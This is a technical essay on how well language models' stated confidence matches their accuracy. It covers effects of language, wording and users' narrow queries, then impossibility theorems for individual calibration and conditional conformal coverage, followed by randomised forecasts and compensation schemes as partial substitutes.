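In Grimbly's tests, recalibrating each language separately lowered the average calibration error (ECE) on African-language questions from 0.43 to about 0.05. But recalibration can't change which answers get higher confidence, so it didn't help decide which ones to trust. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only about 8% of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about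 a quarter of the AUROC gap that remained at equal English difficulty.

Translated exam questions also leave out much of what people ask about their own countries, such as local history and customs. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions written natively in many languages and about many cultures. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they gave more than 90% confidence. The ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. The first two were among the strongest models available in early 2026, though newer models have since replaced them.

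### Wording

Users also differ in how they phrase the same request. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods of obtaining confidence on eleven models. They wrote ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and measured how much confidence varied when the answer kept the same meaning. On SciQ, which contains science questions, and PopQA, which contains questions about people, places and works, the average standard deviation was between 1 and 11 points, depending on the method, and only 1 or 2 points when the model stated its confidence in words.

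*I-CALM* reached a similar result with five paraphrases per discipline. Within each discipline, the confidence intervals for calibration error overlapped across paraphrases. Law and engineering stood out from the other disciplines under every paraphrase. For most users, then, the subject probably matters much more than small changes in phrasing.

Stated confidence also changed little when a model changed its answer. Xia and colleagues asked models the same question several times and compared answers that differed in meaning, which usually can't all be right. Stated confidence differed between these answers by only 3 to 7 points more than between answers with the same meaning. A user who asks twice and gets contradictory answers will therefore tend to see about the same confidence on both.

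The choice of questions had a far larger effect than the wording. Averaged over the models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on SciQ and 0.61 on PopQA. With ten bins and 1,000 test questions in each set, the limited sample size would inflate ECE by about 0.03 at most.

Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction but not the question. Real users also make typing errors, leave out context and write in fragments, and any of these could affect accuracy and confidence by different amounts.

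### How narrow users' queries are

A model's error on a narrow set of queries matters most to people who rarely ask about anything else. The best evidence on how people's use changes over time comes from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The study used a language model to sort about 813,000 conversations into thirty subject areas and nine kinds of task. Each person's use changed little. Heavy users differed from light users from the start, and the large shifts in overall use came mostly from new users with different habits.

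The number of different subjects and tasks that a user brought to the chatbot also fell by about 10–30% between the first and last quarters of their active days. Because users' habits are stable, much of the within-user correlation is probably the lasting kind, which more conversations don't average away.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. One user's queries covered only four topics, mostly history and government, and another's covered more than twenty. Some users wrote formal, complete sentences, while others left out articles and punctuation. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows one user whose conversations formed two main clusters, one about coding and one about writing emails.

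Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the models separately for each user. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by another. These low correlations suggest that users need different models, but much of the disagreement could be noise, because the average user sent 59 different queries, enough for only about six comparisons for each of the twenty models. The votes also measure people's preferences, and a confident wrong answer can win a vote.

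### Benchmark subjects as stand-ins for users

No published study appears to have measured calibration user by user on real conversation logs. Such a study would need a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right, and the logs usually contain neither. Many requests, such as one for a draft email, have no single right answer. Users are also hard to identify. WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, has only scrambled IP addresses to tell them apart. Hicke and Tomlinson warn that this can count one person as several or several people as one, and the second error would make answers to the same "user" look less correlated than they are. They also found that WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains many automated requests.

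Benchmark subjects are therefore only stand-ins for users, and results on them could understate or overstate the calibration error a user sees. Fifty questions from a programmer about one software library cover a much narrower range than a computer science exam, so the model's errors may be more correlated across those questions than across the exam. If someone asks about cooking, tax and football, some of the errors will cancel. Exam writers also choose questions with clear answers, whereas users often don't know enough about a topic to ask a precise question.

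A study could estimate how much calibration varies between real users from only two graded answers per user, if it had many users, because the within-user correlation r is a correlation between pairs of answers. If the model were 90% confident in each answer and the true r were 0.2, pairs from 2,500 users would estimate r with a standard error of about 0.03. The two queries should come from different conversations, because otherwise the estimate would include errors that last for only one conversation.

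## Why calibration for every single input cannot be guaranteed

Researchers measure calibration by averaging over many questions, and even a narrow slice of a benchmark usually contains dozens or hundreds. Individual calibration cannot be measured this way, because a typical dataset contains each query only once, with one graded answer. No method can guarantee individual calibration from such data, and no test can confirm it, however many queries the dataset contains.

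### Two explanations for the same results

Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions with 70% confidence each and gets about 700 right. One explanation is that each answer had a 70% chance of being right, in which case the confidence is individually calibrated. Another is that the model had a 100% chance of being right on 70% of all possible questions and a 0% chance on the rest, with no pattern to which questions are in which group. The confidence is then 30 percentage points too low on the first group and 70 points too high on the second, an average gap of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 points.

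The results are equally likely under both explanations. In each case, the model has a 0.7 probability of answering each new question correctly, independently of the others. The number of right answers averages 700 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the Brier score averages 0.21. Every other statistic also has the same distribution under both explanations. A test that passes the model 95% of the time when its confidence is individually calibrated will therefore also pass it 95% of the time when its confidence is off by 42 points on average.

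Testing a million questions instead of 1,000 would only measure the overall 70% more precisely. Seeing the same question twice would help distinguish the two explanations, because two independent results on one question match 58% of the time under the first (0.7² + 0.3²) and always under the second. But random samples rarely contain repeats. In 1,000 draws from a billion equally common questions, the chance of any repeat is at most 0.05%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this fact in several impossibility proofs. They replace the true distribution with a huge pool of cases whose outcomes are fixed, and show that a small sample from the pool looks almost exactly like a sample from the original.

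The second explanation works only if the errors follow no pattern detectable in the data. If they all concerned tax law, sorting the questions by subject would reveal the pattern. Passing every available test doesn't establish individual calibration, but data can refute it. A model that gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right is overconfident on average, so its confidence can't be right for every question.

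### The theorem for numerical forecasts

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for forecasts of a number, such as a patient's blood pressure. The forecast for input x is a probability distribution, and h[x](y) is the forecast probability that the outcome Y is at most y. If the forecast distribution is the true one, h[x](Y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, the outcome is below the forecast median half the time and below the forecast's tenth percentile a tenth of the time. The error at x is the area between the cumulative curves of the actual distribution of h[x](Y) and this uniform distribution.

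Their Proposition 1 applies to any distribution in which no single input has positive probability, any deterministic forecaster, and any test that takes the forecaster and a finite dataset and outputs yes or no. If the test outputs yes with probability κ above zero, then there is another distribution under which it outputs yes with probability at least κ, although the forecaster's error is at least 1/4 at essentially every input. The proof uses the same reasoning as the example with 1,000 questions.

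1. For each input x, draw one outcome from its true distribution and call it g(x). In the new distribution, x always has the outcome g(x).
2. Sample n inputs. They all differ, because no input has positive probability, so the sample uses each g(x) at most once. If g itself is random, the data have exactly the same distribution as before.
3. The test's chance of answering yes, averaged over all possible g, is therefore still κ. At least one particular g must give a chance of κ or more.
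4. Under that g, every input has a fixed outcome, so h[x](Y) is a single number c for each input instead of being spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The constant 1/4 is the smallest possible distance between a single point and the uniform distribution. The cumulative curve of a point at c jumps from 0 to 1 at c, while the uniform curve rises along the diagonal. The two triangles between the curves have a total area of c²/2 + (1 − c)²/2, which is smallest at c = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. So even a forecaster whose median always equals the outcome has an error of 1/4, because its forecasts are too spread out for outcomes that never vary.

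It follows that no learning algorithm can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster of this kind. If one could, it would also provide a test for individual calibration, because anyone could accept whatever forecaster the algorithm produced as calibrated. The result applies to deterministic forecasters but not randomised ones.

Averaging over large groups doesn't avoid the problem if the groups can be arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for subsets containing up to half of all inputs. Once g has fixed the outcomes, they split the inputs by whether the outcome is below the forecast median or not. One of these sets contains at least half of the distribution. On that set, h[x](Y) stays within one half of the interval from 0 to 1, so its distribution is at least 1/8 from uniform. Nobody could identify this set in advance, because its definition depends on the outcomes.

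### Sets of answers that cover every input

The same obstacle applies to conformal prediction when the goal is conditional coverage, at some level 1 − α such as 90%, instead of marginal coverage. Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in work published in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution. For numerical outcomes, any method with this guarantee must produce prediction sets of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring.

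Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that also applies to multiple-choice questions. If a method has conditional coverage of 1 − α for every distribution, then whenever inputs don't repeat, its prediction set for any input x contains any given candidate answer y, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. On a question with four options and a 90% target, each option must be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set contains at least 3.6 options on average. Returning all four options with 90% probability, and an empty set otherwise, also achieves 90% coverage with an average of 3.6 options.

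The proof alters the true distribution so that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces the input x together with the answer y, and otherwise behaves as before. Under the new distribution, y is the only possible answer to x, so a method with conditional coverage must include y with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n cases from the new distribution differs from an ordinary sample with probability at most nε. With 1,000 cases and an ε of one in a billion, that is at most one in a million. The method must therefore include y almost as often under the original distribution. Letting ε shrink to zero shows that it must include y with probability at least 1 − α there too.

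The conclusion holds for every distribution without repeated inputs, including very simple ones. A method that is safe against every hidden exception must allow for exceptions even where there are none, so it cannot give short intervals just because the data are well behaved. *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) restates the result for numerical outcomes, where the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the result from the theory of hypothesis tests, for a broad class of ways to measure the size of a set.

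A guarantee for a particular calibration sample is much easier to get than one for a particular query. The usual conformal guarantee averages over both, so someone with an unlucky calibration sample could get average coverage below 90% on future queries. Duchi presents Vovk's bound on this shortfall. With 10,000 past queries in the calibration sample, coverage is at least 88.8% with 95% probability over the choice of those queries. This coverage is still an average over future queries, so the bound doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular query.

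### The cost of covering every subgroup

A natural compromise is to require coverage for subgroups instead of single inputs. To show why this matters, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. They require coverage of 1 − α within every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction d of the population.

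Their Lemma 1 shows that an ordinary conformal method can achieve this if its overall coverage target is high enough. A method with marginal coverage of 1 − αd misses the true answer in at most a share αd of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one subgroup that makes up a share d of the population, the miss rate there is at most αd/d = α. To guarantee 95% coverage this way in every subgroup that contains a tenth of the population, overall coverage must be 99.5%, because αd is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

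If a million users send equally many queries, each user's share is one in a million. The same calculation then requires overall coverage of 99.999995%, so the method could miss only one query in 20 million. That coverage would protect every user, since the argument works for any way of dividing up the queries, including by sender.

| Smallest subgroup covered at 95% | Overall coverage needed | Past cases needed for a finite threshold | Half-width of the interval if errors are normal |
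|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 1.96 standard deviations |
| One tenth | 99.5% | 199 | 2.81 standard deviations |
| One millionth | 99.999995% | About 20 million | 5.45 standard deviations |

The third column follows from how conformal prediction sets its threshold. With too few past cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores available, so the set has to include every answer. The last column shows that when large errors are extremely rare, the extra width can be modest. The interval for one millionth is less than three times as wide as the ordinary one. It isn't obvious that language models' large errors are this rare. If a model gives its lowest score to the true answer of a multiple-choice question even once in a million queries, a set that misses only one in 20 million has to include nearly all the options nearly all the time.

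Barber and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that no cleverer method does much better. Let L(1 − β) be the shortest average length that any method could achieve with marginal coverage 1 − β if it knew the true distribution. When inputs don't repeat, every method that covers all subgroups of share d has an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαd).

The variable c accounts for methods that shorten the average length by aiming for even higher coverage than Lemma 1 requires and then returning an empty set at random in a small share of cases. This reduces the length very little. The fraction in front is never below 1 − α, and L(1 − cαd) is never below L(1 − αd), because higher coverage can't allow shorter sets. With α = 0.05, the average length is therefore at least 95% of L(1 − αd), the shortest possible length at the stricter overall target.

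The requirement is hard to meet because it includes every subgroup of the given size, even sets of queries with nothing in common. Users care about subgroups they can recognise, and a guarantee that covers only a limited family of groups is easier to meet.

### Intervals for the chance of a right answer

Coverage concerns sets of answers, but a user wants to know the chance q(x) that a particular answer is right. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies intervals for this kind of probability, such as a model's report that its chance of being right is between 65% and 75%. Barber requires the interval to contain q(X) with probability 1 − α only on average over queries, which is weaker than requiring this for each query.

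Even this guarantee is too strong in general. Barber proves that if it holds for every distribution, then whenever inputs don't repeat, the interval must also contain Y with probability at least 1 − α. Since Y is either 0 or 1, the interval must often include 0 or 1. This is again because the data can't rule out that every q(x) is 0 or 1.

Suppose the true chance is 70% for every query and the target is 90%. Even if the interval always contains 1, it must also contain 0 at least two thirds of the time, because 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. Barber also derives the smallest possible average length, which doesn't depend on the number of past queries. When the true chance is the same for all queries, the formula gives these minimum average lengths for 90% intervals.

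| True chance of a right answer | Minimum average length (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90 |
| 70% | 83 |
| 90% | 50 |
| 95% | 25 |
| 99% | 5 |

When the true chance is 50%, no method gives shorter intervals on average than the useless procedure of returning the whole range from 0 to 100% nine times out of ten. The intervals become short only when the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which makes the outcome itself easy to predict. Barber constructs a method whose average interval length approaches the minimum as the data grows, provided the true chances can be learned from enough data.

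### Why average calibration can be certified

The same difficulty can affect average calibration. If a model's confidence varies continuously, no two queries share the same value, so estimating accuracy at each value is as hard as estimating it for each query. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any upper bound on the ECE that is valid for every distribution must then usually be at least E|Y − h(X)|, the average distance between confidence and outcome. For example, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly between 50% and 100% has a true ECE of zero, but its average distance is 1/3. A valid 95% upper bound will therefore be at least 1/3 in at least 95% of samples, however large the samples are.

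A recalibration method can guarantee low calibration error if it rounds confidences. Suppose it sorts them into ten fixed bins and replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy in its bin. With 10,000 graded answers, the expected ECE of the new confidences is at most 0.022, whatever the distribution. No comparable guarantee is possible for a method that always keeps different confidences different, such as temperature scaling, which adjusts confidences with a single parameter. If every answer has a 70% chance of being right, no such method can guarantee an ECE below 0.21 for all distributions.

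Another solution is to use a different measure, the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change in confidence that would make a model perfectly calibrated. Unlike the ECE, it changes little when confidences change slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper bound on it that holds without assumptions about the distribution and can be close to zero.

An observer can certify average calibration because many queries can share a confidence value, and the observer can check how often the answers given with that confidence are correct. This check is impossible for a query that occurs only once. Grouping it with similar queries would provide a frequency to check, but the resulting guarantee would apply to the group as a whole, not to each query in it.

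### What the theorems assume and leave open

These results concern guarantees that must hold for every distribution. They don't show that any particular model is badly calibrated for individual inputs, or that good individual calibration is rare. In the example with 1,000 questions, the first explanation may well be correct. Zhao and colleagues note that their own training method doesn't always produce individually calibrated forecasters. Its success depends on the data and on inductive bias (the assumptions built into a model about which patterns are likely). A forecaster can be individually calibrated through good modelling or luck, but a test on data of this kind can't certify that it is.

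The theorems also assume that no input has positive probability. Text queries violate this because some people type exactly the same question. Vovk points out that the theorem doesn't apply to an input seen many times, since a conformal method can give narrow predictions using only earlier cases with that same input. A company could therefore check its model's confidence separately for each of the thousand most common queries it receives. Measuring a 70% success rate to within about 5 points takes roughly 320 graded results per query. Long, specific queries containing a user's own details almost never recur, so the theorems are a good approximation for them. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite later work by Lee and Barber that extends the bounds to inputs that can repeat but have a very large number of possible values.

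The third assumption is that q(x) need not be smooth, so it can jump between 0 and 1 for two nearly identical queries. If similar queries have similar chances of a right answer, a query's neighbours can stand in for repeats of it. Critics can reasonably say that patternless jumps are implausible and that the theorems concern a case few users face. But nobody can determine how smooth q(x) is from the same data, so a guarantee based on smoothness depends on an assumption that those data cannot confirm.

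Finally, the theorems concern guarantees for a finite amount of data. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024), citing Lei and Wasserman, notes that conditional coverage is possible asymptotically. If the data are suitably smooth, coverage for individual inputs approaches the target as the sample grows. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a method can approach the target without anybody knowing how much data it needs to get close.

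### Asking a model the same question many times

Language models are unusual in that the same input can be tested repeatedly, provided the model samples its replies at random. A doctor can't observe the same patient's outcome a hundred times. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital a hundred times and names Canberra in 70 replies and Sydney in the other 30. Its success rate on this question is about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If it gave 70% confidence before replying, that confidence was about right for this question.

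Two replies per question are enough to check individual calibration on average over many questions. Let h be the model's confidence for a question, set before it replies, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the results of two independent replies, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Both have mean q(x), so the product (Y₁ − h)(Y₂ − h) has mean (q(x) − h)². Its average over questions therefore estimates the mean squared gap between confidence and the true chance. This average can distinguish the two explanations for the 1,000 results. Its expected value is 0 if every answer has a 70% chance of being right and 0.21 if every outcome is fixed, and with 1,000 questions its standard error is at most about 0.007.

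This is the same calculation that links within-user correlation to the spread between users, but with questions in place of users. It limits how many questions can have large gaps but doesn't identify which ones do. For example, if the mean squared gap is 0.01, at most 4% of questions have a gap above 50 percentage points. The result also applies only to questions drawn from the same collection.

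Asking repeatedly is less helpful to a user with a new question. The user needs the correct answer to grade the replies, and a user who already has it doesn't need the model's confidence. Without it, the user can measure only how consistent the model is, and a model can consistently give a wrong answer, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital a hundred times. Success on one question also doesn't guarantee success on the next.

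### Second-moment coverage

Repeated measurements also improve what conformal prediction can promise. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, consider data with several independent outcomes for each input. Let m(x) be the chance that the prediction set misses the outcome for input x. Marginal coverage requires the average of m(X) to be at most α, while conditional coverage requires m(x) ≤ α for every x. Even with repeats, no method can guarantee conditional coverage with finite intervals if new inputs never match old ones. Lee and colleagues therefore aim for an intermediate condition, which they call second-moment coverage:

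E[m(X)²] ≤ α².

The left-hand side equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of miss rates between inputs, so a method with a large variance must have a lower average. The condition also limits how many inputs can have a high miss rate. With α = 0.1, marginal coverage allows up to 20% of inputs to have a miss rate above 50%, while second-moment coverage allows at most 4%.

Their method, HCP², scores outcomes as ordinary conformal prediction does but sets its threshold from pairs of them.

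1. For each past input with at least two outcomes, take a pair of them and record the smaller of their two scores. With more than two outcomes, do this for every pair and give each input the same total weight.
2. Set the threshold so that about a share 1 − α² of these smaller scores lie at or below it, with a small correction for the number of inputs. For α = 0.1, this is roughly the 99th percentile.
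3. Use this threshold for the new input.

The smaller of two scores exceeds the threshold only if both do. Because the outcomes are independent given the input, this happens with probability m(x)². Controlling how often the smaller score exceeds the threshold therefore controls the average of m(X)². The guarantee applies only to the kind of inputs that have at least two measurements, but this restriction makes no difference if the number of measurements is unrelated to the input.

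Applying the same idea to triples or larger groups of outcomes would control higher powers of the miss rate and move closer to conditional coverage, but it would require much more data. At α = 0.1, a finite threshold needs at least 99 past inputs with pairs and 999 with triples. Lee and colleagues consider the extension impractical unless the number of inputs is massive.

One test of HCP² used simulated data with 1,000 inputs, two outcomes per input and a target miss rate of 20%, so the target for the second moment of the miss rate was 0.04. In one setting, the outcomes were much noisier for some inputs than for others. With a score that didn't adjust for this, HCP, the paper's standard method for repeated data, had an average miss rate of 20% but a second moment of 0.111, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points between inputs. HCP² reduced the second moment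 to 0.041, but its intervals were much wider and its average miss rate fell to 10%. With a score that adjusted for the noise, HCP already had a second moment of 0.041, and HCP² reached 0.039 with intervals of similar width. The stronger guarantee therefore requires much wider intervals only when the underlying model doesn't already identify which inputs are hard to predict.

### Fixed questions with fixed answers

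For many questions, asking again provides no new information. If a question has one correct answer and the model always gives the same reply, q(x) is 0 or 1, and an individually calibrated confidence must equal q(x). The second explanation for the 1,000 results therefore describes what normally happens when a model of this kind answers factual questions.

The same is true of a model that samples its replies, once a user has read one. Before the reply, 70% was a reasonable confidence for the question about Australia's capital, but afterwards the right figure is 100% if the reply is Canberra and 0% if it is Sydney. Users normally see a confidence attached to the reply, and that confidence can be individually calibrated only if it reveals whether the reply is correct.

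The formulas for repeated data give the same result. When Y₁ and Y₂ are always equal, the product (Y₁ − h)(Y₂ − h) is (Y₁ − h)², and its average is the Brier score. The entire Brier score is then individual calibration error, so a model that gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.21 even though it is calibrated on average. HCP² also loses its advantage. If the prediction set depends only on the question and the correct answer never varies, each m(x) is 0 or 1 and equals its square. Second-moment coverage at α = 0.1 then means missing at most 1% of answers overall, which is ordinary marginal coverage with a 99% target.

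A confidence between 0% and 100% in a fixed fact can therefore only describe a group of questions, such as those for which the model has similar evidence. Someone who sees 70% beside an answer learns how often similar answers are right, and the usefulness of that information depends on which answers count as similar.

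## Randomised forecasts and compensation as substitutes

A confidence based on similar answers is still an average for each user. Two methods instead provide a guarantee for each case, although nobody knows its true probability. Zhao and colleagues add randomness to the forecast, so the guaranteed frequencies come from the forecaster's own random draws. In *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions*, Zhao and Ermon (2021) have the forecaster pay users whose decisions rely on a wrong probability. Neither method contradicts the impossibility theorems. Randomised forecasts may have to be extremely wide to be individually calibrated, and compensation doesn't correct the probabilities.

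### Calibration from coin flips

The randomised method is for numerical outcomes. For each forecast, the system draws a seed r, a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outputs a distribution that depends on both the input x and r. Let h[x, r](y) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y. If y is the actual outcome, the method aims for

h[x, r](y) = r, for every r between 0 and 1.

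With r = 0.9, for example, the outcome should be at the 90th percentile of the forecast.

Suppose a user asks for the population of a town, and the model's best guess is 50,000. The system forecasts a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10,000 and uses r to shift its centre. With r = 0.5 the centre is 50,000, with r = 0.9 it is 37,200, and with r = 0.1 it is 62,800. If the true population is 50,000, it falls below the forecast median in half of the draws of r, and the interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains it in 80% of them. The forecast is therefore individually calibrated for this question, even though the population is a fixed number.

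One known outcome per input is enough to test the condition, because the system knows r. Zhao and colleagues prove that passing the test implies approximate individual calibration. If h[x, r](y) differs from r by ε or more in at most a share δ of cases, then for any larger tolerance ε′, the individual calibration error is at most ε′ for all but a share

δ(1 − ε)/(ε′ − ε)

of inputs. The proof first shows that the error at an input is at most the average distance between h[x, r](y) and r there. If too many inputs had a large average distance, more than a share δ of cases would have to fail the test.

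Suppose 100 of 10,000 test cases are off by at least 0.05. Then, with 95% confidence, δ is at most 2.2%, and the theorem limits the error to at most 0.15 for about 79% of inputs, on a scale where the largest possible error is 0.5. The theorem doesn't identify which inputs those are.

The protection also weakens for small groups. If the error is at most ε for all but a share δ of inputs, then a group that makes up a share s of the inputs has an error of at most ε + δ/s. For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the bound is 0.10. For a user who sends one query in a million, the bound is useless unless δ is well below one in a million, because all the inputs with larger errors could come from that user.

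### Training and experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network that takes x and r and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Their training loss has two parts:

(1 − α) · average of |h[x, r](y) − r| + α · negative log-likelihood.

The first part rewards calibration, but useless forecasts can minimise it. If a forecast distribution is extremely wide, its cumulative probability hardly changes over the plausible outcomes, so it can be close to r at all of them. The second part penalises forecasts that give the actual outcome a low probability density, which favours sharpness. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and values near 0 put almost all the weight on calibration.

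One experiment predicted crime rates in US neighbourhoods. The researchers measured calibration on the worst-calibrated group containing 20% of the test data, and on the worst group defined by one or two recognisable features. Lower values of α almost always improved calibration on both, but made the forecasts less sharp. Ordinary recalibration improved calibration on the whole test set but did little for the worst groups. With ordinary training, the worst recognisable groups included neighbourhoods with an above-median share of Black residents before recalibration, and neighbourhoods with an above-median share of immigrants after it.

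The results for recognisable groups are stronger evidence than those for the worst fifth of the test set, because a search for the worst fifth of a finite test set will pick out some cases by chance. If the search uses the outcomes, even a perfect deterministic forecaster will look badly calibrated.

The other experiment simulated a bank that forecasts customers' creditworthiness. The bank approved customers whose forecast chance of being unqualified was at most 25%, and lost 3 units for each unqualified customer it approved. The randomised forecaster earned the bank less than an ordinarily trained one when customers applied at random, but more when customers knew their own creditworthiness and used the results of earlier applications to decide whether to apply. In the second case, fewer unqualified people applied.

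A deterministic forecaster that overrates somebody approves that person every time. If the randomised condition holds exactly, an unqualified customer can be approved only when r is 0.25 or less, so at most a quarter of the time. Calibration therefore limits approvals of unqualified customers to 25% of all applications, not 25% of all approvals, as Zhao and colleagues describe it. If nobody qualified applies, every approval is a mistake. An unqualified customer who can apply ten times, with a new seed each time, could have up to a 94% chance of at least one approval.

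The simulation suited the method because each customer's score was a classifier's prediction plus a little noise, so the input almost determined the score. Randomisation has a separate use when an adversary can choose the outcomes over time. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) proves that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee calibration in that setting.

A later test was less favourable to the randomised method. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) compared it with several deterministic methods using ECE, which for numerical forecasts is the average gap between a percentile level and the share of outcomes below that forecast percentile. Across eight standard datasets, the mean ECE was 0.077 for the randomised method and 0.038 for a method that estimates uncertainty from nearby cases. Across ten plasma measurements from a nuclear fusion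 device, it was 0.126 for the randomised method and between 0.033 and 0.047 for three alternatives. The randomised forecasts were also generally the least sharp on the fusion data. Chung and colleagues suspect that the assumption of a normal distribution was the cause. An individually calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of zero, so the trained networks were far from individually calibrated.

### What a user asking for numbers would gain

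Randomisation could help a user with narrow queries. Suppose somebody asks for the populations of fifty towns in one region and receives an 80% interval for each. If a deterministic model has outdated figures for the whole region, nearly all of its intervals might miss the true populations. If the randomised condition holds, each interval has an 80% chance of containing the true population, independently of the others, because the seeds are independent. The share of intervals that contain the true population has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, however closely related the questions are.

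But the random shifts must be large compared with the model's errors. In the earlier example, the 80% intervals contain the town's population in 79% of draws if it is 52,000, but in only 24% if it is 70,000. Raising that to 79% would require a standard deviation of 100,000, which would make each interval about 256,000 wide and useless for a town of this size. With normal forecasts, a system could meet the condition exactly only if it knew the answer, because the median of its forecast for r = 0.5 would have to be the true value.

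The guarantee also disappears when a user asks several times and averages the forecasts, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If the best guess of 50,000 is right, the average forecast always has its median at 50,000, so the truth always falls at the 50th percentile, while calibration requires it to fall at different percentiles. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove more generally in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that an average of different calibrated forecasts is too spread out. Yet a user who wants the best estimate has good reason to average, because averaging removes the random shifts.

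Zhao and colleagues say their method is most useful when the input almost fixes the outcome, so that the uncertainty comes from the model's limitations. This is true of factual questions with numerical answers, but not of questions about how long a repair will take. With shifted normal forecasts like those in the town example, even a model that could output the true distribution of repair times would need forecasts about 4.5 times as wide as that distribution to keep the average distance from r down to 0.05. Reporting the true distribution would be individually calibrated without any randomisation.

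Randomness may be unnecessary under stronger assumptions. *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods* (Liu, Cai and Li, 2023) gives a deterministic method whose estimated percentiles approach the true ones for individual inputs. Liu and colleagues argue that the impossibility proof by Zhao and colleagues does not rule this out, because it uses outcomes that are fixed for each input. Zhao and colleagues had already noted, however, that deterministic forecasters would still fail if the outcomes varied slightly. Liu and colleagues' result assumes that percentiles change gradually between similar inputs, and they prove that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without this assumption.

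### Why coin flips don't help with correctness

Zhao and colleagues leave yes/no outcomes to future work. To see the difficulty, suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the system tosses a coin to decide whether to show a confidence of 60% or 80%. The coin has no effect on the answer, so the answer is right 70% of the time whichever confidence the system shows, and both confidences are wrong. The system can be calibrated for this query only by always showing 70%, which requires knowing the true chance.

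When the outcome is a number, randomly shifting the forecast can put it above or below the fixed true value with the stated frequency. A yes/no outcome has no intermediate values for the forecast to move past. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if we create such values by spreading each outcome randomly over a range of cumulative probabilities, the condition becomes equivalent to average calibration. For a single query, the forecast must again equal the true chance.

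### Compensation for wrong probabilities

Zhao and Ermon start from the old idea that believing a probability means being willing to bet at the corresponding odds. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so her expected gain is $4. She then bets with the forecaster, paying $6 if the product works and receiving $6 if it doesn't. She ends up with $4 either way, and the bet is fair if the forecast is correct.

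In general, let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let μ be its forecast probability. The forecaster also states a margin c, claiming that the true probability is between μ − c and μ + c. The user chooses an action a, which leads to a loss l(a, Y), with gains counted as negative losses. The user's stake is the difference between the two possible losses:

b = l(a, 1) − l(a, 0).

The forecaster pays the user b(Y − μ) − |b|c, and a negative amount means that the user pays. Since l(a, Y) = l(a, 0) + bY, the user's total loss is

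l(a, 0) + bY − b(Y − μ) + |b|c = l(a, 0) + bμ + |b|c.

The outcome Y cancels out, so whatever the true probability is, the user's loss equals the expected loss under the forecast plus |b|c, which works like an insurance premium. Alice's stake is −12, so a margin of 0.05 would cost her 60 cents and leave her with $3.40.

This guarantee protects Alice's money but does not ensure that she makes a good decision. If the product's true chance of working is 10%, using it without a bet would lose her 80 cents on average, so she should not use it. With the bet, she uses it and still ends up with $4, while the forecaster loses $4.80 on average. She may also have missed a better treatment.

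People who know the outcome in advance can exploit a forecaster that accepts such bets. To counter this, Zhao and Ermon's algorithm raises the margin, c, after losses and lowers it after gains. They prove that if stakes are bounded, the forecaster's average loss per bet approaches zero, even if users and outcomes are adversarial. Convergence can be slow. The bound on the average loss is roughly proportional to the inverse fourth root of the number of bets, so sixteen times as many bets would halve it, while the bound on the total loss would grow about eightfold. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small margin. If the forecasts are poor or many users are better informed than the forecaster, c can rise, which worsens every user's guaranteed result.

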